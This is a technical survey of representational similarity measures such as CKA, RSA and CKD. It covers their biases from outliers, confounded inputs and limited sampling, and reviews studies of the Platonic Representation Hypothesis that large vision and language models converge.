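Here ρ is the share of inputs that are not shifted, m is the average position of those inputs, and r² is the average squared distance of all inputs from the centre. D is the effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances of the principal components. In the example ρ is 1/2, ‖m‖² is 1, and r² and D are both 2, so the limit is 0.71. The formula doesn't include the direction of the shift.

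The limit can also be zero. Suppose X gains a third neuron that responds with strength c to inputs 2 and 3 and is silent for inputs 1 and 4, and the next layer doesn't use it. Inputs 1 and 4 don't move and average to (0,0), so m is zero. CKA with the original layer is √(32/(32 + c⁴)), which is 0.33 when c is 4 and 0.06 when c is 10, although the next layer's output and everything computed from it stay the same.

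A single outlier can bring the score close to zero if it lies far enough away. With 10,000 inputs, 25 effective dimensions and an outlier that starts at a typical distance from the centre, the score approaches about 0.0005 as the outlier moves farther out. But if the outlier moves in a direction that the layer wasn't using, it must go about 59 times the typical distance to halve the score.

Davari and colleagues also describe an optimisation procedure that can raise or lower the CKA between networks without substantially changing what they do. This shows that a CKA score doesn't guarantee how similarly two networks behave, but because the manipulation is deliberate, it doesn't show how often scores are misleading after ordinary training.

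Other changes have similar effects. If one network has 100 copies of X's first neuron and another has 100 copies of X's second, each with its outgoing weights divided by 100, the two compute the same function but have a CKA of 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can reduce the score to zero. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong, irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can reduce CKA to at most roughly √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions and P the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that bound is about 0.1.

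In all these cases the distances between inputs did change, so a lower score is correct if the question is about geometry. The score becomes misleading when someone takes it as evidence that two networks behave differently.

Someone who cares only about which inputs are closer than others needs a score that stays the same when a distortion keeps all the distances in the same order. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that CKA can change under such a distortion, whereas RSA with a rank correlation would not. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) proposes a version of CKA that first approximates the curved surface on which the data lie, partly in response to doubts about CKA's reliability.

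### Blocks of nearly identical layers

Outliers as extreme as those in the calculation occur in trained networks, and they explain a pattern that at first seemed to be a finding about depth. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) used linear CKA to compare every pair of layers within each network, for ResNets of many widths and depths trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In small networks, the map of scores looked like a checkerboard. As the networks got wider or deeper, a large square of very high scores appeared, usually in the last two of the three stages. This block structure also appeared in networks without skip connections.

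Blocks also appeared when the team trained narrower networks on less data, so the blocks depend on a network's capacity relative to its training set, not on size alone. The layers within a block shared one principal component, which accounted for most of the variance in each layer. When the team removed that component from the activations, the blocks almost disappeared.

Layers outside the blocks resembled the corresponding layers of networks with other widths and depths, but each network's block was unlike any other's, even when only the seed differed. This happened because each network had its own dominant component, which outweighs all the others in CKA. If the first component holds 90% of each layer's variance and ten others hold 1% each, two layers that share the other ten but not the first have a CKA of about 0.001.

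Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the dominant component to a small group of images whose values along it were orders of magnitude larger than the median. These images looked alike. For one seed of a 164-layer ResNet they had blue backgrounds, and for another, white ones. In networks trained on medical images of tissue, the shared feature could be a clear pink background.

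The team confirmed this by replacing whole images with a single colour. In the network that responded to blue backgrounds, solid blue images produced even larger activations than the originals, while solid white ones produced much smaller activations. The pattern was reversed in the network that responded to white.

Then they left the most dominant 10% of images out of the comparison. The blocks vanished in all three networks they examined, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough. The networks had not changed, so a map that seemed to describe the architecture depended on a minority of the test images. RBF and cosine kernels gave weaker blocks than the linear kernel, but were also sensitive to the dominant images.

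Accuracy doesn't depend on the blocks either. Penalising any layer whose first component explained more than 20% of the variance removed the blocks, and the networks classified images just as well. Randomly altering the colours of the training images also reduced the blocks. The map of scores was mostly in place by the 20th of 300 epochs, but the dominant images kept changing until much later, so a representation can change while its map stays nearly the same.

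The blocks in the CKA scores reflected an actual similarity, since the layers did share their largest direction. The earlier study also found that some layers in a block could be removed with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that some of the redundancy was real. But the scores could not show that a shade of blue was responsible for the blocks. Kornblith and Raghu, who had helped introduce CKA and SVCCA, discovered the cause by looking at the images.

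### Similarity inherited from the inputs

The choice of images can also make unrelated networks look alike. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in the first layers of any network, whatever it has learned. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) call input similarity a confounder, a shared cause that makes two things correlate without any direct link between them.

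In one experiment, two "random" networks were made from a ResNet trained on ImageNet by adding different large random numbers to all its weights. The first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99. The original network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of only 0.95, although they should have had more in common. The experiment used just 20 images, which may partly explain the high scores. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that CKA tends towards 1 even for unrelated random tables when there are many more neurons than inputs.

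The correction of Cui and colleagues subtracts from each layer's similarity matrix K a multiple of the inputs' own similarity matrix K⁰:

dK = K − αK⁰,

where α is the number that leaves the smallest remainder. They then compute CKA on the two remainders, after an adjustment that makes them valid kernels. Suppose that each layer's matrix is the sum of a shared part of length 3, inherited from the inputs, and a part of length 1 that is unrelated to everything else. The cosine between the two matrices is 9/10, and after the subtraction it is 0. In the experiment, the corrected score was 0.43 for the two random networks and 0.72 for the original and fine-tuned ones.

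The corrected score still matched layers correctly across five networks trained from different seeds, so CKA's success at that task doesn't depend on inherited similarity alone. The corrected score was also better than plain CKA at telling trained networks from random ones. Cui and colleagues compared an ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the fourth of eight blocks, all 50 scored as significantly more similar to the ImageNet network than random networks did. With plain CKA, none or 28% of them did, depending on how the random networks were made. From the fifth block on, both scores failed almost completely at this, perhaps because networks trained on different classes differ there.

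The fine-tuning results look more dramatic, but they rest on only four languages. The team fine-tuned a language model on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and expected it to change more for languages less like English. The rank correlation with the similarity between languages was −0.36 for plain CKA and 0.92 for the corrected version.

Removing the influence of the inputs from the similarity scores barely strengthened their link with behaviour. Across 50 ResNets, the correlation between representational similarity and similarity in accuracy on corrupted images rose from 0.139 to 0.145, which is still weak. The corrected scores may be a better measure of what training added.

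### High RSA scores between different systems

RSA has the same weakness. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) demonstrate it in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, using two systems whose workings they know exactly. Both systems internally represent objects described by two features. One uses an RBF kernel, so the similarity of two objects depends on the straight-line distance between them. The other uses a cosine kernel, so similarity depends only on the angle between the objects as seen from the origin.

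The researchers built two datasets, each with one animate and one inanimate category. The two systems' tables of similarities were highly correlated on birds and bicycles but had a low correlation on dogs and aeroplanes, although neither system had changed. This can happen if birds and bicycles lie in different directions from the origin, so that both distance and angle separate them, while dogs and aeroplanes lie in roughly the same direction but at different distances, so that only distance separates them.

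Dujmović and colleagues describe a mimic effect, in which a confound in the stimuli makes different systems look alike, and a modulation effect, in which the score depends on the stimuli chosen for the test. In further studies they extend the demonstration to deep networks and to recordings from monkey and human cortex. They argue that the usual datasets make the problem likely because objects fall into nested categories and many different features follow that hierarchy.

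Defenders of these scores propose controlling the stimuli. The dogs and aeroplanes are one such control, because they separate two explanations that are confounded in the birds and bicycles. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did something similar when they correlated human and monkey dissimilarities within categories as well as across them. A larger sample does not replace these controls. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA between image models was stable with 10,000 images, while CKA with a narrow-bandwidth RBF kernel needed 30,000 and depended more on which images were used. This stability shows that another sample from the same source would give the same score, but a confound common to the whole source would remain.

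### Symmetries in the stimuli

Experimenters often use controlled stimuli that vary along a circle, such as lines at every angle. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* that networks can encode the same stimuli of this kind equally well and still have different similarity matrices.

Their simplest example has four ReLU neurons whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the stimulus, or zero if the cosine is negative. If all four preferred directions rotate by the same angle, a linear readout can be rotated to match and still recover the stimulus exactly.

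With four stimuli at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and an offset of 0, each stimulus fully activates one neuron, so the dot product between any two different stimuli is 0. With an offset of 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons at 0.71, and neighbouring stimuli share one neuron, so their dot product is 0.5. After centering, the first rows of the two dot-product tables are (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) and (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results over all four rows gives 2. The tables have lengths √3 and √2, so CKA is 2/√6 ≈ 0.82.

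To see whether this happens in trained networks, the researchers took one image of a handwritten character, rotated it to 180 angles, and trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct the rotated images. Each network ended up with its own offset. The more two networks' offsets differed, the lower their CKA (a correlation of −0.91). The offset had almost no relation to how well a network reconstructed the images (a correlation of 0.03). Cui and colleagues' correction can't remove this effect in general.

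The effect shrinks quickly as the number of neurons with equally broad responses grows. In the simple model, changing the offset moves an entry of the normalised similarity matrix by up to 0.5 with four neurons, 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with sixteen. But training can bring the effect back. In one experiment, 15 neurons gradually lined up in four directions, and in another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons.

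Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth don't think the dependence on offset is always a fault. An offset of 0 gives each of the four stimuli its own neuron, while an offset of 45 degrees mixes them, and a neuroscientist may want to know which code a brain uses. The two codes are also equivalent only for tasks that treat all angles alike, and reading, for example, is not such a task. To ignore the offset, a measure would have to take the symmetry of the stimuli into account, and researchers seldom know all the symmetries of natural images.

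## How much of a high score comes from too few inputs or neurons?

A score computed from a limited sample of inputs and neurons can differ systematically from the one an unlimited sample would give, an error called estimation bias. For CKA, too few inputs raise the score and too few neurons lower it, so a single score can contain both errors.

### Comparing an input with itself

Each diagonal entry of a similarity matrix is the dot product of one input's responses with themselves, so it is never negative. The other entries can have either sign. When two layers are unrelated, the products of their matching off-diagonal entries tend to cancel, but the products of their diagonal entries can't, so CKA still comes out above zero.

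Suppose every activation in two layers is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The layers have p₁ and p₂ neurons, and there are n inputs. Each diagonal entry of the first layer's matrix is about p₁, and each off-diagonal entry is about 0, with a variance of p₁. CKA's numerator is then about np₁p₂, all of it from the diagonal. The squared length of the first matrix is about np₁² + n²p₁, and the second follows the same pattern. Dividing gives

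CKA ≈ 1 / √( (1 + n/p₁)(1 + n/p₂) ).

The true similarity is zero, but if both layers have the same width, the expected score depends on the ratio of neurons to inputs:

| Neurons per input | Expected CKA of two random layers |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* tested this with pairs of random matrices that had 1,024 rows, one per input. One matrix always had 1,024 columns, and the other had between 10 and 250,000. By the formula, the score should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range. It can approach 1 only if both matrices have many more columns than rows.

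### Leaving out the diagonal

HSIC, the unnormalised score inside CKA, is an average over inputs drawn independently of one another. The usual formula also counts combinations in which the same input appears twice. An unbiased estimate averages only over combinations of distinct inputs, making it a U-statistic. This correction goes back to *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation* (Song, Smola and colleagues, 2007), which used HSIC to choose the dataset features that depend most on the labels.

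In practice, one sets the diagonal of K to zero and replaces every other entry by

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (rᵢ + rⱼ)/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2)),

where rᵢ is the sum of row i and t is the sum of the whole table, both without the diagonal. After doing the same to the other layer's table, one multiplies the two entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by n(n − 3). Kornblith and colleagues put this estimate into all three HSIC terms of CKA in an updated version of their paper. The result, debiased CKA, can range from −1 to 1.

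For the square X and the rectangle Y, debiasing lowers linear CKA from 0.78 to 0.59. The debiased score equals their RSA score with Pearson correlation, which also leaves out the diagonal, but the two scores don't match in general. For X and Z, which share one of their two directions, debiasing lowers CKA from 0.50 to −0.50. With only four inputs, that is the lowest score possible for two layers that each have two equally strong, uncorrelated neurons.

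The random-matrix test gave debiased scores near zero at every width. The same paper then compared two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with human brain recordings. The recordings were fMRI responses to 720 images and magnetoencephalography (MEG) responses to 1,854 images, each from three participants. MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields. As controls, the researchers replaced the brain data with random numbers or shuffled its rows so that the responses no longer matched the images.

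With the usual CKA, the networks scored high against random numbers. The real fMRI data scored only slightly higher than the shuffled data, and the real MEG data scored no higher. Debiased CKA was zero for the random numbers and the shuffled data, slightly positive for the real fMRI data and zero for the real MEG data. Only the debiased scores showed the familiar pattern in which early visual areas match a network's lower layers and later areas its upper layers.

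Brain regions also differ in size. The first visual area had 997 voxels on average, and a face-selective area in the left hemisphere had 112. With 720 images, random numbers in place of the 997 voxels would score about twice as high against any given layer as random numbers in place of the 112. Size therefore partly determines how regions rank by the usual CKA.

The researchers suggest that shuffled data still score well because the usual CKA responds to the general structure of brain activity. There is a simpler explanation. Averaged over every possible shuffling of the rows, linear CKA is exactly

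√(D₁D₂) / (n − 1),

where D₁ and D₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions of the two layers, (Σλ)²/Σλ². Shuffled scores therefore depend on how many dimensions each system's responses spread over and on the number of inputs. This also shows when the bias matters. Two layers with 50 effective dimensions have a chance level of 0.005 with 10,000 inputs, however many neurons they have, but 0.51 with 100 inputs.

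Spreading activity over more dimensions raises the usual CKA score. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), a study of language models, found that adding noise equally in all directions raised the usual score but not the debiased one, and that shuffling the similarity matrices had the same effect.

### Too few neurons

Brain recordings capture only a small fraction of neurons, and debiased CKA doesn't correct for the small sample. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to CKA's denominator. The numerator and denominator both use HSIC, a sum of squared covariances over pairs of neurons. The numerator pairs neurons across the two systems, but the denominator pairs neurons within each system, so some pairs match a neuron with itself. These pairs contribute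 the neuron's squared variance, which is always large. With few neurons, they make up much of the sum, so the denominator is too big and the score too low.

For neurons with equal variance, the expected debiased score is approximately the true CKA divided by

√( (1 + (D₁ − 1)/p₁)(1 + (D₂ − 1)/p₂) ),

where p₁ and p₂ are now the numbers of recorded neurons. If two recordings sample the same representation, so that the true CKA is 1, the formula gives these scores:

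| Neurons recorded from each system | 10 effective dimensions | 100 effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The factor multiplies the true score, so a true score of zero stays at zero. This made the random matrices a misleading test of sensitivity to the number of neurons. Debiased CKA no longer depends on that number when two systems are unrelated, but Chun and colleagues point out that this doesn't carry over to related systems.

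Their own estimator also drops the pairs that match a neuron with itself. They tested it on recordings from two monkeys, with about 1,000 electrodes each across the visual areas V1, V4 and IT. They split the electrodes in one region of one animal into two groups, which should have a CKA of 1 if both sample the same population. The usual and debiased scores were well below 1 and depended strongly on the number of electrodes, while the new estimate was close to 1 even with few electrodes.

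Between the two monkeys, the corrected CKA was about 0.6 in V1, 0.45 in V4 and 0.3 in IT. The late layers of ResNet18 and CORnet-S match IT less well than their early layers match V1, but the match between the monkeys falls by a similar factor, so relative to that standard the networks do about equally well in all three areas. The uncorrected scores for V4 and IT were still changing when the team used every available electrode.

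Undersampling can also make similar representations look different. Chun and colleagues used CKA to compare how the same V1 neurons respond to images of two object categories. Debiased CKA was low, which would suggest that V1 separates the categories. Correcting for the limited number of neurons sampled gave an estimate near 1, which is more plausible for an area that responds to simple visual features.

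### Which components disappear

The correction by Chun and colleagues fixes the overall score but doesn't show which parts of the representation a small recording loses. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* tracks each principal component separately. With few neurons, the components of the recorded data are mixtures of the true ones. The strongest components stay nearly intact, while the weaker ones are so mixed that they hardly resemble the originals.

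As the number of recorded neurons falls, a strong component can abruptly become unrecognisable in the data. Suppose one component has variance s and all the others have variance 1. The recorded data contain a recognisable version of the strong component only if s exceeds 1 + √(n/p), where n is the number of inputs and p is the number of recorded neurons. With 200 inputs and 30 neurons, the threshold is about 3.6. Below it, the corresponding component in the data points in an almost random direction.

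This can reverse a ranking of models. In a simulation with those numbers, the researchers built one model that shared the brain's three strongest components and another that shared the next three. The second model had the higher true SVCCA score, but the first scored higher on the sampled neurons because the components it shared were easier to recover. This problem seems smaller for linear CKA. According to Chun and colleagues' formula, a small brain recording lowers the scores of all fully observed models by the same factor on average, so their order stays the same.

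To estimate the true score, the researchers assume that the variances of the brain's components fall as a power of their rank. They fit the exponent to the data, calculate how much mixing to expect, and search for the true overlaps that would best explain the observed ones. In simulations with a true similarity of 1, this gave estimates close to 1 from about 20 neurons. When they applied the method to 20 of the 103 neurons recorded in visual area V2, every model's estimated similarity rose. The true similarity to V2 is unknown, so this shows only the direction of the correction. The method also assumes that averaging over repeated trials has removed most of the measurement noise.

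### A distance that can be estimated without bias

Even the estimator by Chun and colleagues is not completely unbiased, because it divides one estimate by the square root of two others. Xiong and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA can exist. In their proof, every neuron in one system has the same response curve, φ₁. In the other system, each neuron has that curve with probability q and an unrelated curve, φ₂, with probability 1 − q. The true CKA is then

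q / √(2q² − 2q + 1).

An experimenter who records N neurons from the second system learns about q only by counting how many of them have the curve φ₁. The expected value of any estimate based on that count is a polynomial in q of degree at most N. CKA is not a polynomial in q, so no estimate of it can have the right expected value for every q. The squared Procrustes distance, which is 2 − 2√q in this example, is not a polynomial either, so it also has no unbiased estimator.

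Their alternative, the Centered Kernel Distance (CKD), is the distance between the two centered similarity matrices, after dividing each by its number of neurons:

CKD² = HSIC(K,K) + HSIC(L,L) − 2·HSIC(K,L).

In the example this equals 2(1 − q)², a polynomial of degree 2, so two neurons are enough for an unbiased estimate. The general estimator sums unbiased estimates of the three terms, leaving out every combination that repeats an input or a neuron.

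Xiong and colleagues also bound the variance of this estimate. Writing ε for 1/n + 1/p₁ + 1/p₂, the variance is at most a constant times

CKD²·ε + ε².

The bound is tighter when the two systems are more alike. The rate doesn't depend on the dimension of the input space, which is high for natural images. Estimating a single neuron's full response curve is much harder. By a standard result for moderately smooth curves, halving the error takes 64 times as many inputs if they vary along 10 dimensions, and about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as many if they vary along 100.

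The bound can also help in planning an experiment. With 10,000 images and 50 neurons from each system, ε is 0.04, but with 100 images and 100 neurons it is 0.03. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the numbers of images and neurons about equal, unless one is much easier to increase. Simulated networks, trained image networks and monkey recordings all followed the predicted pattern, but the variance of CKA was much less regular.

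Brain responses also vary from one presentation of an image to the next. If this noise is independent across neurons, the CKD estimate stays unbiased with a single presentation per image. If neurons share some of the noise, the two systems can look more or less similar than they are, and recording more images or neurons doesn't correct this. Two presentations per image are enough to remove the bias, because the estimator can take the responses of the two neurons in each product from different presentations. Cross-validated distances in RSA use the same idea.

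A drawback of CKD for comparing networks is that it depends on the overall size of the activations. The CKD between a layer and a copy with every activation doubled is nonzero, although their CKA is 1. Xiong and colleagues claim only that CKD's errors are easier to predict, not that it is a better measure.

Ordinal scores also avoid comparing an input with itself. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* proposes indices that use sets of three or four distinct inputs to test whether the same inputs are closer together in both systems. These indices are also U-statistics, and their error bounds tighten as the number of inputs grows, but the bounds treat the neurons as fixed.

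### Shuffling as a baseline

Many scores, including SVCCA and PWCCA, have no standard debiased version. Researchers can estimate the chance level of these scores by shuffling the rows of one layer's activation matrix, just as they shuffle stimulus labels in RSA. Shuffling preserves the number of neurons, the variances and the effective dimensions, so the shuffled scores estimate what two unrelated layers with the same properties would get.

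For X and Y, the 24 possible orders give linear CKA scores of 0.78, 0.70 and 0.08, eight times each. The average is 0.52, as √(D₁D₂)/(n − 1) predicts. Debiased CKA gives the same 24 scores as the RSA shuffling test, and they average zero.

The baseline can also correct for searching over many pairs of layers. If researchers compare every layer of one 12-layer network with every layer of another and report the best match, they are choosing the highest of 144 scores. If chance scores varied independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest would average about 0.05. Researchers can correct for this by repeating the whole search in every shuffle and comparing the best true score with the best shuffled ones. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for network width and this kind of selection when examining claims that large models converge.

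Shuffling doesn't correct for having too few neurons. Two recordings of the same representation would score only about 0.17 if each had 20 neurons and the representation had 100 effective dimensions. Comparing this score with the shuffled baseline could show that it is above chance, but not that the true value is 1. Shuffling also doesn't rule out confounds. If two networks score high only because both respond to the colour of the background, shuffling the images destroys that agreement too, so the unshuffled score will be far above the baseline. Shuffling only within categories is a stricter control for checking whether broad categories produce the whole score.

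### What to report with a score

A CKA of 0.5 is the chance level for two random layers with 1,000 neurons each and 1,000 inputs. With 50,000 inputs, the chance level for the same layers is 0.02. Readers therefore need more than the score to interpret it:

- the exact formula, including whether it is debiased for inputs, for neurons or for both
- the number of inputs, where they came from, and the number of times each was presented if the responses are noisy
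- the number of neurons in each system, and whether they are all of its neurons or a sample
- the effective number of dimensions of each system, which determines how large both biases are
- the shuffled baseline, and whether it repeats any search for the best layer
- the uncertainty from resampling both inputs and neurons

Xiong and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for the last of these, but warn that it is unreliable for CKD when the distance is close to zero. They suggest a permutation test instead for testing whether two representations are identical.

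## Are large models converging on the same representations?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained with different objectives on different data "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when one is trained only on images and another only on text. This much-discussed claim about large models rests on comparisons between models of different sizes, where chance levels that depend on a model's width matter most.

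The Platonic representation hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and sentences are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models recover more and more of the world that casts them. Because it describes a trend, it goes further than the finding that wide networks trained from different random seeds learn similar representations.

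### Counting shared neighbours

An image model and a language model can't take the same input, so Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the 10 other images with the closest activations in the vision model, and for its caption, the 10 other captions with the closest activations in the language model. The score is the share of the 10 that appears in both lists, averaged over all the images. Identical representations score 1, and unrelated ones score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

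The language models came from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. The vision models were transformers trained in several ways, such as labelling images, filling in hidden patches, or (in CLIP) matching images to captions. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models, and the trend was nearly linear. But the score reached only 0.16, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference.

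"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared the representations of 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 image classification tasks had more similar representations, while those of the weaker models differed from one another in many ways.

In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", Huh and colleagues first used CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They considered CKA too strict because it depends on the similarity of every pair of inputs, even unrelated ones such as an orange and Bill Gates. They devised CKNNA, a nearest-neighbour variant that becomes CKA when the neighbourhood includes every input. The trend grew clearer as they shrank the neighbourhood. Changing the measure after it showed so weak a trend is a reason for caution, although most of the eight measures they tried ranked the vision models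 similarly.

### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. The first is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ. The second is that if a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to find it. The third is that deep networks tend to learn simple solutions, a bias that Huh and colleagues suspect grows with size.

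They also describe what the shared representation might be, using an idealised world made of separate events. Suppose a model learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time or came from random moments, and bases its answer on the dot product of their representations. The best dot product is then, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information

PMI(a,b) = log( P(a,b) / (P(a)·P(b)) ),

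where P(a,b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If two events each have a probability of 0.1 and occur together with a probability of 0.04, their PMI is log 4, or 1.39. Now suppose every event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. The two pictures then occur together as often as the two sentences do, so a vision model and a language model should both arrive at 1.39. The same holds for every pair of events, so the two models end up with the same similarity matrix.

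The argument depends on the one-to-one match. But the caption "a dog on a beach" fits many photographs, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from a reviewer of the paper. Huh and colleagues accept that models can't fully converge if their inputs contain different information. Consistent with this, they found that longer, more detailed captions raised the scores.

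### What survives a correction for chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models. Some had up to eight times as many neurons in a layer as there were inputs, and the larger models also had more layers to search for a good match. To correct for both, the team used a shuffled baseline that repeats the search, and took the score τ that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded. The calibrated score is

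(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score s is below τ. With a τ of 0.30, for example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.14.

They then checked how closely each score followed the ranking of the language models by capability:

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw score | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
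| CKNNA | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

The trend mostly disappeared in measures that use all the distances, but not in measures that compare neighbours. SVCCA also lost its trend, and CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends on the exact distances between close inputs, showed no agreement after calibration. Models therefore seem to agree increasingly on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. The team calls this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and considers it a refinement of the Platonic representation hypothesis. Two models that share all their distances also share their neighbours, but the reverse need not be true.

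### Structure and geometry

CKA differs from neighbour overlap in two ways. It uses all pairs of inputs rather than only close ones, and it uses numerical similarities rather than only the identities of the neighbours. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that comparing the two measures therefore can't show which difference matters. They separate relational structure (which inputs are connected) from metric geometry (the sizes of the distances) and measure each at a local and a global scale.

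The measure of global structure compares the two models' minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. A tree is built by going through the pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and adding a link whenever it joins two groups that are still separate. With 1,024 inputs, each tree has 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that appear in both trees, whatever their lengths.

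To bring in geometry, they keep the same links and neighbours but give each shared one a weight of

exp( −|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ ),

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models, adjusted for overall scale, and τ here sets how strict the test is. If one length is 20% greater than the other, the weight is 0.83 when τ is 1, 0.16 when τ is 0.1, and practically zero when τ is 0.01.

| Strictness τ | Local score, share remaining | Global score, share remaining |
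|---|---|---|
| No distance requirement | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test has to give lower scores, as You and colleagues point out, so the table alone is weak evidence about convergence. Their stronger evidence is that the rise in agreement with model size flattened as they tightened the test, at both the local and global scales. Without the distance requirement, the rise remained after calibration at both scales. They conclude that structure converges at both scales and that geometry converges much less.

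The part of this conclusion about global structure is less secure. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The global score therefore partly counts shared nearest neighbours, which may explain its rank correlation of 0.968 with the local score across the 204 pairs. You and colleagues acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

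### How close is a neighbour?

Among 1,024 images, the 10 nearest neighbours of a photograph are the closest 1%, and they may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a photograph of a car. In a small collection, any other car may be the nearest neighbour for both the vision model and the language model because nothing is closer. In a large collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose and the language model's is a caption about the same make of car, so the two no longer match.

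The team kept the same queries and enlarged the collection being searched. With the vision model DINOv2 and a version of OpenLLaMA, the score for 10 neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still far above chance, but it amounts to less than one shared neighbour for every ten queries. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so enlarging the collection doesn't lower the score this much for every pair. When the team instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the agreement between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew.

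This changes how to interpret the Aristotelian result. Gröger and colleagues call neighbour overlap local, but their neighbourhoods also covered about 1% of the inputs. Koepke and colleagues argue that the agreement left after calibration reflects broad categories and disappears in truly small neighbourhoods.

One study tested how far vision and language models agree on ImageNet photographs with long machine-written captions, using the scores between two vision models on the same photographs as a ceiling. CKA between vision and language reached 83–92% of that ceiling, while RSA with a rank correlation reached only 51–58%. The three largest principal components gave the best RSA agreement, 0.75, and adding the rest lowered it to 0.55. Models of the same kind agreed on the smaller components, so those components were not noise. Longer captions helped only up to 100–250 words, so missing detail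 in the captions doesn't seem to explain the whole gap.

These results support coarse agreement between the models, but they don't perfectly fit the idea that the models disagree most about fine detail. Within single ImageNet classes, RSA between vision and language models reached 77–85% of its ceiling, a larger share than for the whole collection. The ceilings differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the models share more than categories.

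### Does the trend hold for newer models?

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, with the original 1,024 images. They fitted a line to the older models' scores and checked whether it predicted the newer models' scores. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average, because agreement with DINOv2 had levelled off. On two benchmarks closer to text prediction, the old trend partly continued.

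Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute part of the levelling-off to poor captions. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model, and correlated the neighbour scores with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short captions of web images | 0.26 (not significant) |
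| Wikipedia captions | 0.46 |
| Detailed human descriptions | 0.66 |
| The same descriptions, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

A caption's length matters less than whether it describes what is in the picture. Agreement with a vision model correlated just as strongly with scores on a test of science questions, but not significantly with scores on a mathematics test, so it is not a general measure of a language model's ability.

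The two results are compatible. A correlation across 21 models, including old and weak ones, can be positive even if the trend has levelled off among the strongest. Extending a line fitted to the older models to newer ones tests whether it has levelled off. Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 images and 10 neighbours, so their results concern the same coarse agreement.

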